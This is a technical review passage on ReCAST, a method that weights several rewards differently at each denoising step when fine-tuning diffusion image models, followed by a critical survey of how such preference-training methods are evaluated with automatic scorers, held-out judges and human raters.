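ReCAST builds on the training method that Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, developed for online reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the model generates a group of images, and the program converts each image's score into a number $r$ between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for the group average. It then adds noise to the finished images, as Diffusion-DPO does, so it needs no stored trajectories and works with any sampler. The loss is

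$$\mathcal{L}=r\,\lVert v^{+}-v\rVert^2+(1-r)\,\lVert v^{-}-v\rVert^2,\qquad v^{\pm}=v_{\text{old}}\pm\beta\,(v_\theta-v_{\text{old}})$$

where $v$ is the true velocity between the image and the noise, $v_{\text{old}}$ is the prediction of the model that generated the images, and $v_\theta$ is the prediction of the model in training. For a single image, the loss is lowest when

$$v_\theta-v_{\text{old}}=\frac{2r-1}{\beta}\,(v-v_{\text{old}})$$

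Training therefore moves the model towards images with $r$ above 0.5 and away from those with $r$ below 0.5. Images with $r$ at exactly 0.5 have no effect.

Zheng and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium reached 0.98 on GenEval within about 1,000 training steps, compared with 0.95 for Flow-GRPO after more than 5,000. When they removed the second term of the loss, training collapsed almost immediately. Training was more stable when noisier steps had more weight, and it collapsed when the weight fell as noise increased.

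With several rewards, the usual approach is to add them first and derive one $r$ from the sum. *MARBLE* (2026) objects that this hides which rewards a given image is informative about. ReCAST still adds the rewards, but it uses a different sum at each step:

$$r_t(x_0,c)=\sum_i T\,W_{i,t}\,r_i(x_0,c)$$

Here $r_i$ is the score from reward $i$, $T$ is the number of steps, and $W_{i,t}$ is the weight of reward $i$ at step $t$. Weighting the rewards separately at each step fits easily into DiffusionNFT, because predicting the velocity at each noise level is a separate regression problem.

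### How early a reward can tell images apart

To decide when a reward should count, Chen and colleagues measure how well the final image's reward can be predicted from a noisy image. They take the distribution of the current model's outputs and make a second version that weights each image in proportion to its reward. They add the same amount of noise to both distributions and measure how much they still differ.

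Their measure is the Rényi divergence, a family of measures with an adjustable order. At order 2, which they use in all training runs, it is

$$D_{i,t}=\log\,\mathbb{E}\big[\rho_{i,t}(x_t)^2\big],\qquad \rho_{i,t}(x_t)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[r_i\mid x_t]}{\mathbb{E}[r_i]}$$

The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the average reward of the images that $x_t$ could become, divided by the average reward of all images for the prompt. $D_{i,t}$ is the reward's discriminability at step $t$. When $x_t$ is pure noise, nothing about the final image is determined yet, so the ratio is always 1 and the discriminability is 0.

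Suppose half of the finished images match the prompt and earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. Halfway through generation, half of the noisy images have a 93 per cent chance of matching once finished, and the rest have a 7 per cent chance. The ratios are then 1.86 and 0.14, their mean square is 1.74, and the discriminability is $\log 1.74=0.55$. For finished images, the ratios are 2 and 0, and the discriminability is $\log 2=0.69$.

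Discriminability accumulates, so using it directly as a weight would count early information again at every later step. Chen and colleagues use the gain from one step to the next:

$$\Delta D_{i,t}=D_{i,t-1}-D_{i,t}$$

Step $t-1$ is less noisy than step $t$. In the example, the gain is 0.55 in the first half of generation and 0.14 in the second. Adding up the gains cancels the values in between, as with the improvements in Stepwise-Flow-GRPO. Pure noise has a discriminability of 0, so the sum is the discriminability of the finished images, which is 0.69 here.

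No gain can be negative, because adding the same noise to two distributions can only make them harder to tell apart.

Stepwise-Flow-GRPO measures the improvement at each step of a single run. ReCAST averages its gains over many prompts and applies the same curve to every image, so it can't identify the step that merged the cat's leg with the dog.

### Estimating the gains with GPT Image 1.5

In principle, the program could estimate these gains from the model's own images. Chen and colleagues tried this with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and got jagged curves and very small total gains: 0.016 for CLIPScore, 0.020 for HPSv2 and 0.001 for PickScore. They found that using sixteen times as many completions did not make the curves smoother, and concluded that the model rarely produces images good enough to serve as examples of high reward.

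They therefore borrow images from a stronger generator, GPT Image 1.5. The program adds noise to each borrowed image at every level, has Stable Diffusion finish each noisy image 16 times, and scores the results. At order 2, the estimated gain is

$$\widetilde{\Delta D}_{i,t}=\log\mathbb{E}\big[\mu_{i,t-1}\big]-\log\mathbb{E}\big[\mu_{i,t}\big]$$

where $\mu_{i,t}$ is the average reward of the completions from a borrowed image noised to step $t$. With a little noise, Stable Diffusion restores most of the borrowed picture and its high score. With a lot of noise, it draws a picture of its own. The gain is therefore largest at the noise levels where the borrowed picture loses its lead.

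This is a sensible way to measure timing, but it doesn't measure quite the quantity that the theory defines. The estimated gains add up to the logarithm of the ratio between GPT Image 1.5's average score and Stable Diffusion's. For CLIPScore the total was 0.245, which means GPT Image 1.5's average was about 28 per cent higher. The theory instead compares Stable Diffusion's images with the same images reweighted by reward. If CLIPScore varies little between those images, reweighting hardly changes the distribution, and the tiny total estimated from Stable Diffusion's own images may be close to correct.

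Chen and colleagues prove that the error in each gain is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^+\,\Vert\,\pi_i^+\big)}$$

where $\pi^+$ is the distribution of the stronger generator's images, $\pi_i^+$ is the reweighted distribution for reward $i$, and KL is a standard measure of the difference between them. The bound is useful only if the two are close. A different generator, with its own style, probably isn't close to a reweighted Stable Diffusion, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the curves are biased.

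The curves depend little on which strong generator is used. Replacing GPT Image 1.5 with Nano Banana Pro gave curves that correlated at 0.85 to 0.92 with the originals and peaked within two steps of them. Both generators could share the same bias, though.

Chen and colleagues chose the Rényi divergence over the more familiar KL divergence because its estimate stays finite when some rewards are zero. If a noisy image already has two objects and the prompt asks for one, all 16 completions may score zero. An estimate of the KL divergence would then include the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity. The Rényi estimate avoids this by averaging the rewards before taking the logarithm.

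### Fixed totals for rewards and steps

The gains aren't yet usable as weights, because they don't respect the user's budget. ReCAST arranges the weights in a matrix with one row for each reward and one column for each step, and fixes the totals in both directions:

$$\sum_t W_{i,t}=\lambda_i,\qquad \sum_i W_{i,t}=\frac{1}{T}$$

The row total $\lambda_i$ is the share of the budget that the user gives to reward $i$. The column totals give every step the same total weight.

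The program first divides each reward's gains by their average, which keeps the shape of the curve and removes its size. It then takes the exponential of each result, $K_{i,t}=\exp(\overline{\Delta D}_{i,t})$, and looks for the matrix closest to $K$, in the sense of KL divergence, that has the required totals. The solution multiplies each row and each column of $K$ by a constant:

$$W_{i,t}=a_i\,K_{i,t}\,b_t$$

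Sinkhorn's algorithm finds the constants by rescaling the rows to their totals, then the columns, and repeating until both are right.

Take two rewards with equal budgets and two steps. The fidelity reward from the example above has normalised gains of 1.6 early and 0.4 late. An aesthetic reward has a flat curve, with gains of 1.0 and 1.0. The exponentials are 4.95 and 1.49 for fidelity, and 2.72 and 2.72 for aesthetics. Rescaling each row to 0.5 gives 0.38 and 0.12 for fidelity, and 0.25 and 0.25 for aesthetics. The early column now adds up to 0.63 and the late one to 0.37, so the program rescales the columns, which disturbs the rows again. The process settles at these weights:

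| | Early step | Late step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Aesthetics | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The aesthetic reward's weight shifts toward the late step, even though its own curve is flat, because fidelity takes up most of the early step's fixed total. With a third reward that peaked late, the aesthetic weight could have shifted toward the early step instead. If all the curves were flat, every weight would be 0.25, which is ordinary static weighting.

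These weights are enough to change which of the cat-and-dog images the model prefers. Suppose image A scores 0.80 for fidelity and 0.45 for aesthetics, and image B scores 0.30 and 0.80. Their combined rewards are:

| | Static weights, both steps | ReCAST, early step | ReCAST, late step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Image B | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.62 |

With static weights, A wins at every step, so training reinforces its merged leg. ReCAST makes A win at the early step and B at the late one, which is the result Semi-DPO is meant to produce by relabelling. But the scores still describe whole images, so the late reward also gives A some credit for its layout, which was settled much earlier. If A had led by more, it would have won at both steps.

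### What the measured curves look like

Chen and colleagues expect prompt fidelity to be measurable once a rough layout exists, but they expect an aesthetic reward to give little information until the sample is nearly clean. Their measurements on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium only partly support this.

| Reward | Measured gains |
|---|---|
| GenEval | Sharp peak towards the noisy end |
| OCR, which checks the text in an image with a text-recognition program | Sharp peak towards the noisy end |
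| ImageReward | Sharp peak towards the noisy end |
| CLIPScore, HPSv2, PickScore | Close to uniform |
| Aesthetic predictor | Close to uniform |

The two rule-based checks, GenEval and OCR, fit the intuition, but CLIPScore and the aesthetic predictor don't. CLIPScore mainly measures prompt fidelity, yet its curve is nearly flat. The aesthetic predictor's curve peaks slightly near the noisy end at order 2, and the peak moves to the clean end only at orders of 0.75 or less, which are outside the range Chen and colleagues intended to use. So in practice, an aesthetic reward would move to the later steps because other rewards displace it from the noisy ones, as in the two-by-two example.

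The rewards' peaks also differ more in sharpness than in location. On the text-rendering prompts, CLIPScore and OCR both peaked at step 17 of 25, counting from the clean end, and HPSv2 and PickScore both peaked at step 15.

*Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) also found that much of an image's aesthetic score is settled early. It trained small predictors on the internal activity of partly finished runs. On a large Stable Diffusion 3 model, predictions made 40 per cent of the way through a run had a rank correlation of about 0.71 with the final aesthetic scores, and the correlation was almost the same at 60 per cent. ImageReward seemed to depend mostly on layout and overall match with the prompt, which agrees with its early peak in ReCAST.

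*x-Prediction Is All You Need* (2026) measured scores at successive steps of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and SDXL, and found that content settled very early while one measure of visual quality was still improving over the last six steps. An early noisy image can still show which run will end up ahead if the last steps improve every image by a similar amount, since the scores then rise without changing the ranking. ReCAST's estimate concerns this kind of prediction, because it lets the model finish each image before scoring it, whereas the intuition about aesthetics concerns how well one could judge the unfinished image.

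### Results in two settings

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium in two stages. A warm-up of 120 steps trained it on CLIPScore, HPSv2 and PickScore with equal budgets. Another 60 steps added a fourth reward, which was OCR in one setting and GenEval in the other. In each setting, they tried five budgets, one with equal shares and four that doubled one reward's share, each with three random seeds. This gave 15 matched pairs of runs per setting, each comparing static weights with ReCAST's weights.

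The table shows average scores in the text-rendering setting on prompts not used in training. The aggregate is the sum of the four rewards, counting a reward twice if its budget was doubled.

| | Untuned | Static weights | ReCAST | Pairs won by ReCAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate | 1.642 | 2.867 | 2.920 | 11 of 15 |
| CLIPScore | 0.271 | 0.313 | 0.320 | 13 of 15 |
| HPSv2 | 0.195 | 0.288 | 0.303 | 12 of 15 |
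| PickScore | 0.773 | 0.888 | 0.899 | 15 of 15 |
| OCR | 0.129 | 0.893 | 0.900 | 9 of 15 |

Static weighting achieves about 96 per cent of ReCAST's improvement over the untuned model. ReCAST adds 0.053 to the aggregate, hardly more than the standard deviation of that gain across seeds (0.049). The results for PickScore and CLIPScore are more convincing because ReCAST won nearly every pair.

OCR has one of the sharpest curves but improved by only 0.007, with a standard deviation of 0.046. The three rewards with flatter curves improved more clearly, possibly because they have more influence at the late steps, where OCR now has less weight. At three of the five budgets, ReCAST had the higher average on all four rewards. At the other two, where HPSv2 or CLIPScore had a double share, text accuracy fell by 0.039 and 0.026.

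In the GenEval setting, static weights and ReCAST tied, with aggregates of 2.881 and 2.878 and GenEval rewards of 0.873 and 0.874. GenEval also has a sharp early peak, so we would expect a gain here too if timing were the main source of the improvement. However, held-out judges scored ReCAST higher on average in both settings.

### Removing the column totals

To test the column totals, Chen and colleagues trained versions in which each reward still spent its full budget but followed only its own curve. In the two-by-two example, aesthetics would then keep its weights of 0.25 and 0.25, while fidelity would have 0.38 and 0.12. They ran this test in the text-rendering setting with one seed:

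| Budget | Static weights | Without column totals | Full ReCAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2.385 | 2.424 | 2.465 |
| OCR doubled | 3.248 | 3.351 | 3.356 |
| PickScore doubled | 3.295 | 3.378 | 3.356 |
| HPSv2 doubled | 2.560 | 2.672 | 2.796 |
| CLIPScore doubled | 2.698 | 2.697 | 2.704 |

On average, the curves alone add 0.068 to the aggregate, and the column totals add another 0.031. About four fifths of that 0.031 comes from a single budget, the one with HPSv2 doubled, and there was only one seed, so the evidence that the column totals help is weak.

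The gain from the curves alone is larger, but some of it may come from a general emphasis on early steps, as in discounting, rather than from the separate schedules. Without column totals, rewards that peak early shift the total weight towards noisy steps. Zheng and colleagues had already found that more weight on noisy steps made training more stable. Li and colleagues' step weights, which are the same for all rewards, also did well alone. On FLUX.1-dev, they raised ImageReward from 1.10 to 1.26. Combining them with reward weights raised it to 1.20 but gave better results on the other four scores.

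A more direct test would keep the column totals but swap the curves between rewards, so that CLIPScore, for instance, followed OCR's schedule. If the results didn't change, matching each reward to its own curve wouldn't matter much.

### Curves from an untrained model

ReCAST estimates its curves once, on the untrained model, and never updates them. By the time OCR or GenEval joins the other rewards, the model has already trained for 120 steps. Chen and colleagues repeated the estimate for the text-rendering prompts at the end of one run and found that the total gain over the four rewards had fallen to 3 per cent of its original value. This means that the trained model's images scored almost as high as GPT Image 1.5's on these rewards, so training had closed most of the gap that the original curves described.

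The best timing can also change as a model improves. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Timestep Weighting*, trained a small image model on six rewards, one at a time, with different weights on the noise levels. The best weighting generally put more emphasis on noisy steps when the reward was for making an image look like a car than when it was for matching edge patterns. On three rewards, a schedule that shifted weight from noisy steps towards cleaner ones during training beat the best fixed weighting they tested.

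Ma and colleagues suggest that the best weighting depends on what the model still has to learn, not only on what the reward measures. A model that has already learned good layouts may need less of a fidelity reward's budget at early steps. But they found that short trial runs could usually identify a good fixed weighting, so the best timing probably doesn't change completely during training. Their experiments used one reward at a time, on tiny images, so they don't show how much ReCAST would gain from updating its curves.

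Updating them often would take a lot of compute. A curve with ten steps takes about 15 GPU hours, and the 25-step curves used in training take about six times as long, while one run of the text-rendering stage takes 37 GPU hours. The GPT Image 1.5 pictures for each curve cost another $35 or so, though the same curve can be used for every budget and seed in that stage.

Chen and colleagues list the reliance on GPT Image 1.5 as a limitation because it biases the estimates and because other researchers would have to pay for a proprietary system that may change. They suggest publishing the finished curves so that others can use ReCAST without regenerating the images. To reduce the bias, they propose building a separate set of high-reward images for each reward, or correcting for the difference between the distribution of GPT Image 1.5's images and the one the theory requires.

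## How the methods are evaluated

Most results for these methods come from automatic scorers, and often the same scorer was also used in training. In that case, a higher score shows that training improved the measure it was meant to improve, but not that people would prefer the images. Scorers that were not used in training give better evidence.

| Method | Labels or scorers used in training and data selection | Judges | Used for both |
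|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | Pick-a-Pic labels | Human raters; in later papers, most of the scorers below | None directly, but PickScore learned from the same dataset |
| Discounting (2024) | ImageReward or HPSv2 | The training scorer, aesthetic predictor, human raters | The training scorer |
| SPO | Pick-a-Pic labels and a judge that started as PickScore | PickScore, HPSv2, ImageReward, aesthetic predictor, GenEval, human raters | PickScore |
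| LPO | Pick-a-Pic labels, filtered by CLIPScore, VQAScore and the aesthetic predictor | Aesthetic predictor, GenEval, human raters | Aesthetic predictor |
| TailorPO | One scorer per model | The training scorer, some other scorers, human raters | The training scorer |
| Stepwise-Flow-GRPO, main test | PickScore | GenEval | None |
| Semi-DPO | Pick-a-Pic labels, filtered by PickScore, HPSv2, CLIPScore, ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor | PickScore, HPSv2.1, ImageReward, aesthetic predictor, MPS, GenEval, T2I-CompBench++ | The first four |
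| MCDPO | Pick-a-Pic labels, PickScore, HPSv2, CLIPScore, aesthetic predictor | The same four scorers, ImageReward, MPS, human raters | Four of six scorers |
| ReCAST | CLIPScore, HPSv2, PickScore, and either OCR or GenEval | The training rewards, four held-out scorers, a language model | The training rewards, reported separately |

The overlap matters less when all the methods being compared share it. When Liang and colleagues compared SPO with D3PO and DDPO, they trained those two on PickScore as well. This makes the comparison between the three methods fairer, but the overlap still exaggerates how much each one improved on the untuned model.

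A held-out judge can also miss the same flaws as the scorers used in training. According to *HPSv3* (2025), HPSv2, MPS and PickScore are all versions of CLIP fine-tuned on human preferences, whereas ImageReward uses a different encoder. If CLIP's encoding of an image doesn't capture that a cat's leg merges into a dog, all three CLIP-based models may fail to penalize the flaw.

### What MPS and GenEval add for Semi-DPO

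In Semi-DPO's clean pairs, all five filtering scorers rank the two images the same way as the human label, so training on the label is the same as training on any one scorer's rankings. We expect all five scores to rise whether or not the images get better.

If the model had mostly learned to produce images that these scorers rate highly, its lead over Diffusion-DPO should shrink on measures from outside the group. The table compares the two methods' gains over untuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, using scores from Papernotes' summary of *Learning from Noisy Preferences* and GenEval results from the project page.

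| Measure | Used to filter the data? | Diffusion-DPO's gain | Semi-DPO's gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | Yes | 0.200 | 0.677 | 3.4 |
| HPSv2.1 | Yes | 0.013 | 0.041 | 3.2 |
| PickScore | Yes | 0.446 | 1.083 | 2.4 |
| Aesthetic score | Yes | 0.136 | 0.321 | 2.4 |
| MPS | No | 0.53 | 1.30 | 2.5 |
| GenEval | No | 0.7 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

Semi-DPO's lead on MPS is proportionally about as large as its leads on PickScore and the aesthetic score, so the improvement isn't confined to the scorers used for filtering. GenEval is stronger evidence because it relies mainly on an object detector rather than a model of human preference. On SDXL, though, Semi-DPO's small lead on GenEval could easily be chance, since the benchmark has only 553 prompts.

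Jang and colleagues also tested MCDPO with two scorers not used in training, ImageReward and MPS. They report that, on Stable Diffusion 1.5, MCDPO's win rates over the untuned model exceed Diffusion-DPO's by an average of 14 points on these two scorers and 15 points on the four used in training.

### Over-optimization in ReCAST's GenEval setting

A scorer only approximates what people like. Training pushes the model toward images that score highly, including some that the scorer overrates. At first the score and the real quality usually rise together. With enough training, the model can keep raising the score by exploiting the scorer's mistakes while the images stop improving or get worse. This is called over-optimization, and is a form of reward hacking.

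In ReCAST's GenEval setting, Chen and colleagues kept four judges out of training. Two of these judges, HPSv3 and UnifiedReward-2, are large vision-language models. HPSv3 is the successor to HPSv2 and has about 7 billion parameters.

| Measure | Used in training? | Untuned | Static weights | ReCAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval reward | Yes | 0.244 | 0.873 | 0.874 |
| HPSv2 | Yes | 0.213 | 0.313 | 0.312 |
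| HPSv3 | No | 9.19 | 8.02 | 8.58 |
| ImageReward | No | 1.02 | 1.20 | 1.29 |
| Aesthetic score | No | 5.95 | 5.86 | 5.97 |
| UnifiedReward-2 | No | 2.68 | 2.67 | 2.71 |

HPSv2 and HPSv3 are both meant to predict which images people prefer. With static weights, HPSv2 scores rose by almost half while HPSv3 scores fell by 1.17. If the rise in HPSv2 had come entirely from images that people like better, HPSv3 should have risen too.

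Chen and colleagues attribute the fall in HPSv3 to optimizing for correct composition, since GenEval doesn't measure how good an image looks. That is probably part of the explanation, because HPSv3 didn't fall in the text-rendering setting, which used OCR instead of GenEval. But HPSv2 was included to protect general quality, and it kept rising while HPSv3 fell, so it apparently didn't measure the loss in quality.

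The evidence for over-optimization comes mostly from HPSv3, which can also be wrong. ImageReward went up in the same runs, and the drops in the aesthetic score and UnifiedReward-2 are smaller than the variation between random seeds.

ReCAST recovers about half of the loss on HPSv3, with the same training rewards as static weighting. Its lead of 0.56 has a standard deviation of 0.41 across three seeds, and it won 10 of the 15 matched pairs of runs. If the two methods were equally good, ReCAST would win at least 10 of the 15 pairs about 15 per cent of the time. ReCAST also had the higher average on the other three judges, but all four judges scored the same images, so their results are not independent.

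The results for each budget suggest that a few bad runs strongly affect the averages. When HPSv2 had a double share of the budget, static weights averaged 7.23 on HPSv3 with a standard deviation of 2.74, so at least one of the three runs must have gone badly wrong. This budget accounts for over two fifths of ReCAST's total lead. ReCAST had a similar problem when CLIPScore had a double share, averaging 7.81 with a standard deviation of 2.33. With equal budgets, ReCAST averaged 9.30, slightly above the untuned model, so training on these rewards doesn't have to lower HPSv3.

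The evidence for ReCAST is stronger in the text-rendering setting. All four held-out judges scored its images higher than those from static weighting, and it won 13 of 15 pairs on ImageReward and 11 on HPSv3. Both methods also beat the untuned model on all four.

Over-optimization is easier to see when there is only one reward. In one experiment, *PRDP* (2024) trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the aesthetic score, using 45 animal prompts. PRDP is a reinforcement learning method that penalizes moving away from the original model, and a larger $\beta$ means a stronger penalty.

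| Model | Aesthetic score (trained) | HPSv2 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 5.49 | 0.284 | 0.216 |
| DDPO | 9.52 | 0.263 | 0.199 |
| PRDP, $\beta=0.1$ | 9.70 | 0.265 | 0.204 |
| PRDP, $\beta=1$ | 8.62 | 0.279 | 0.220 |
| PRDP, $\beta=10$ | 7.45 | 0.284 | 0.221 |

With little or no penalty, the aesthetic score rose by about 4 points and both other scores fell. With the strongest penalty, the aesthetic score rose only about half as much, but the other scores stayed at or above their original level. A developer who looked only at the aesthetic score would have chosen a model that had become worse on the other two.

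*Improving Text to Image Generation with Intrinsic Self Confidence Rewards* (2026) introduces SOLACE, which uses the model's own confidence as the reward instead of an outside scorer. Further training with SOLACE improved composition, text rendering and prompt fidelity in a model already trained with an outside scorer, but slightly lowered the model's score from that scorer.

### A language model as judge

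Chen and colleagues also had Gemini 3.5 Flash, a language model that accepts images, compare images produced using ReCAST and static weights for 1,000 text-rendering prompts. It judged each pair in both orders, because such models tend to favour the first image. ReCAST won 57.2 per cent of the judgements overall, 58.0 per cent on prompt fidelity and 55.0 per cent on aesthetics. A program inferred the last two figures from the judge's written reasoning, so they are less direct.

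The overall win rate ranged from 47.8 per cent when PickScore had a double share of the budget to 65.4 per cent with equal shares. Given that spread, the average win rate across the five budgets has a standard error of about 3 points and is roughly two standard errors above 50 per cent.

This comparison would have been more useful in the GenEval setting, where the scorers disagree. Chen and colleagues ran the judge on those images to pick examples for a gallery, but they don't report how often ReCAST won.

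### What human raters were asked

Several of the methods have also been through small human studies:

| Method | Raters | Images | What they judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting (2024) | 20 | 200 prompts | Quality and prompt fidelity together |
| SPO | 10 | 300 pairs | Overall preference, visual appeal and prompt fidelity separately |
| LPO | 5 experts | 200 prompts | Overall preference, visual appeal and prompt fidelity separately |
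| TailorPO | 10 | 225 pairs per comparison | Which image they preferred |
| DeDPO | About 20 | Pairs, with the models' names hidden | Overall preference, visual quality and prompt fidelity separately |
| MCDPO | Number not given | 100 prompts | A ranking of five models' images |

ReCAST relies on automatic judges, and the results on Semi-DPO's project page all come from automatic evaluation too. These two methods aim most directly to favour different qualities at different steps, so separate human judgements of how images look and how well they match the prompt would be especially useful for them.

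An overall vote has the same weakness as the labels in Pick-a-Pic, because an image can win on looks even if it follows the prompt less closely. SPO was evaluated with separate questions, and it won more clearly on visual appeal than on overall preference. Its overall win rate was 52.8 per cent on 300 pairs, which is compatible with a tie because the standard error is about 3 points.

Raters may not judge aesthetics and prompt fidelity independently, even when asked about them separately. SPO's raters didn't notice the shortfall in prompt fidelity that GenEval measured. Liang and colleagues suggest that the two qualities are often blended. A rater may be more lenient about whether an attractive image matches the prompt, whereas GenEval's detector only checks for the objects.

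### Why win rates from different papers don't make a ranking

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, MCDPO won 81 per cent of comparisons against the untuned model, while Kang and colleagues' full method won 67 to 70 per cent against Diffusion-DPO. MCDPO isn't necessarily better, because the opponents were different.

Suppose all the models fit on a single Bradley–Terry scale. In Jang and colleagues' tests, Diffusion-DPO beat the untuned model 67 per cent of the time, or odds of 2 to 1. A method that beats Diffusion-DPO 67 to 70 per cent of the time has odds of 2.0 to 2.3 of winning that comparison. Multiplying the odds gives 4.1 to 4.7 for beating the untuned model, or a win rate of 80 to 82 per cent. The two methods would be about level.

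Even this calculation isn't reliable, since the two papers average over different scorers. The odds also don't necessarily multiply when models have different strengths, such as looks or prompt fidelity. Win rates don't measure how large each win is, so a tiny but consistent improvement can produce a very high win rate.

The choice of prompts also affects the result. On CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, MCDPO beat untuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 57.6 per cent of cases with Pick-a-Pic prompts. With PartiPrompts, a set of 1,632 prompts that test a broad range of abilities, it won in only 50.7 per cent, little better than chance. Papers that name the same prompt set may not use all of it. *FestDPO* uses 500 of the PartiPrompts, with an equal number from each category, so its mix of categories differs from that of the full set. Raw scores also vary with the prompts.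 Untuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scores 9.19 on HPSv3 with ReCAST's GenEval prompts and 12.69 with its text-rendering prompts.

Results can differ even when the model and benchmark are nominally the same. Three groups measured SDXL on GenEval before and after Diffusion-DPO:

| Measured for | Untuned SDXL | Diffusion-DPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPO | 53.4 | 59.6 | 6.2 |
| LPO | 49.4 | 57.8 | 8.4 |
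| Semi-DPO | 55.6 | 58.0 | 2.4 |

The LPO tests used 20 denoising steps and the other two both used 50, so the number of steps can't explain all the variation. The strength of classifier-free guidance may also matter. Jang and colleagues chose the best setting for each method, while Liang and colleagues used the same strength for all models in their GenEval test. The gaps between these measurements are larger than many of the differences that papers report between methods, so only comparisons within one paper, with the same code and prompts, are very useful for judging which method is better.

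### Larger and newer models

Most of these experiments use Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL or Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The main tests on a larger model use FLUX.1-dev and cover SRPO, the step weights of Li, Hao and colleagues, and the pairs with one damaged body part. Semi-DPO's published results cover only Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, and the Papernotes summary lists newer transformer-based models as untested.

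Developers use preference training in their own models. The survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) describes DPO as a basis for powerful open models such as Stable Diffusion 3. This description is of DPO in general, so it doesn't show that developers have adopted separate labels or rewards for each step.

Results on older models probably overstate how much the methods would improve a current one. LPO, for instance, improved Stable Diffusion 3 much less than SDXL. The scorers may also be unable to distinguish well between the best models, since ReCAST's training closed nearly all of the measured gap to GPT Image 1.5. If people still find GPT Image 1.5's pictures clearly better, further training on these rewards would do little to help the smaller model catch up.
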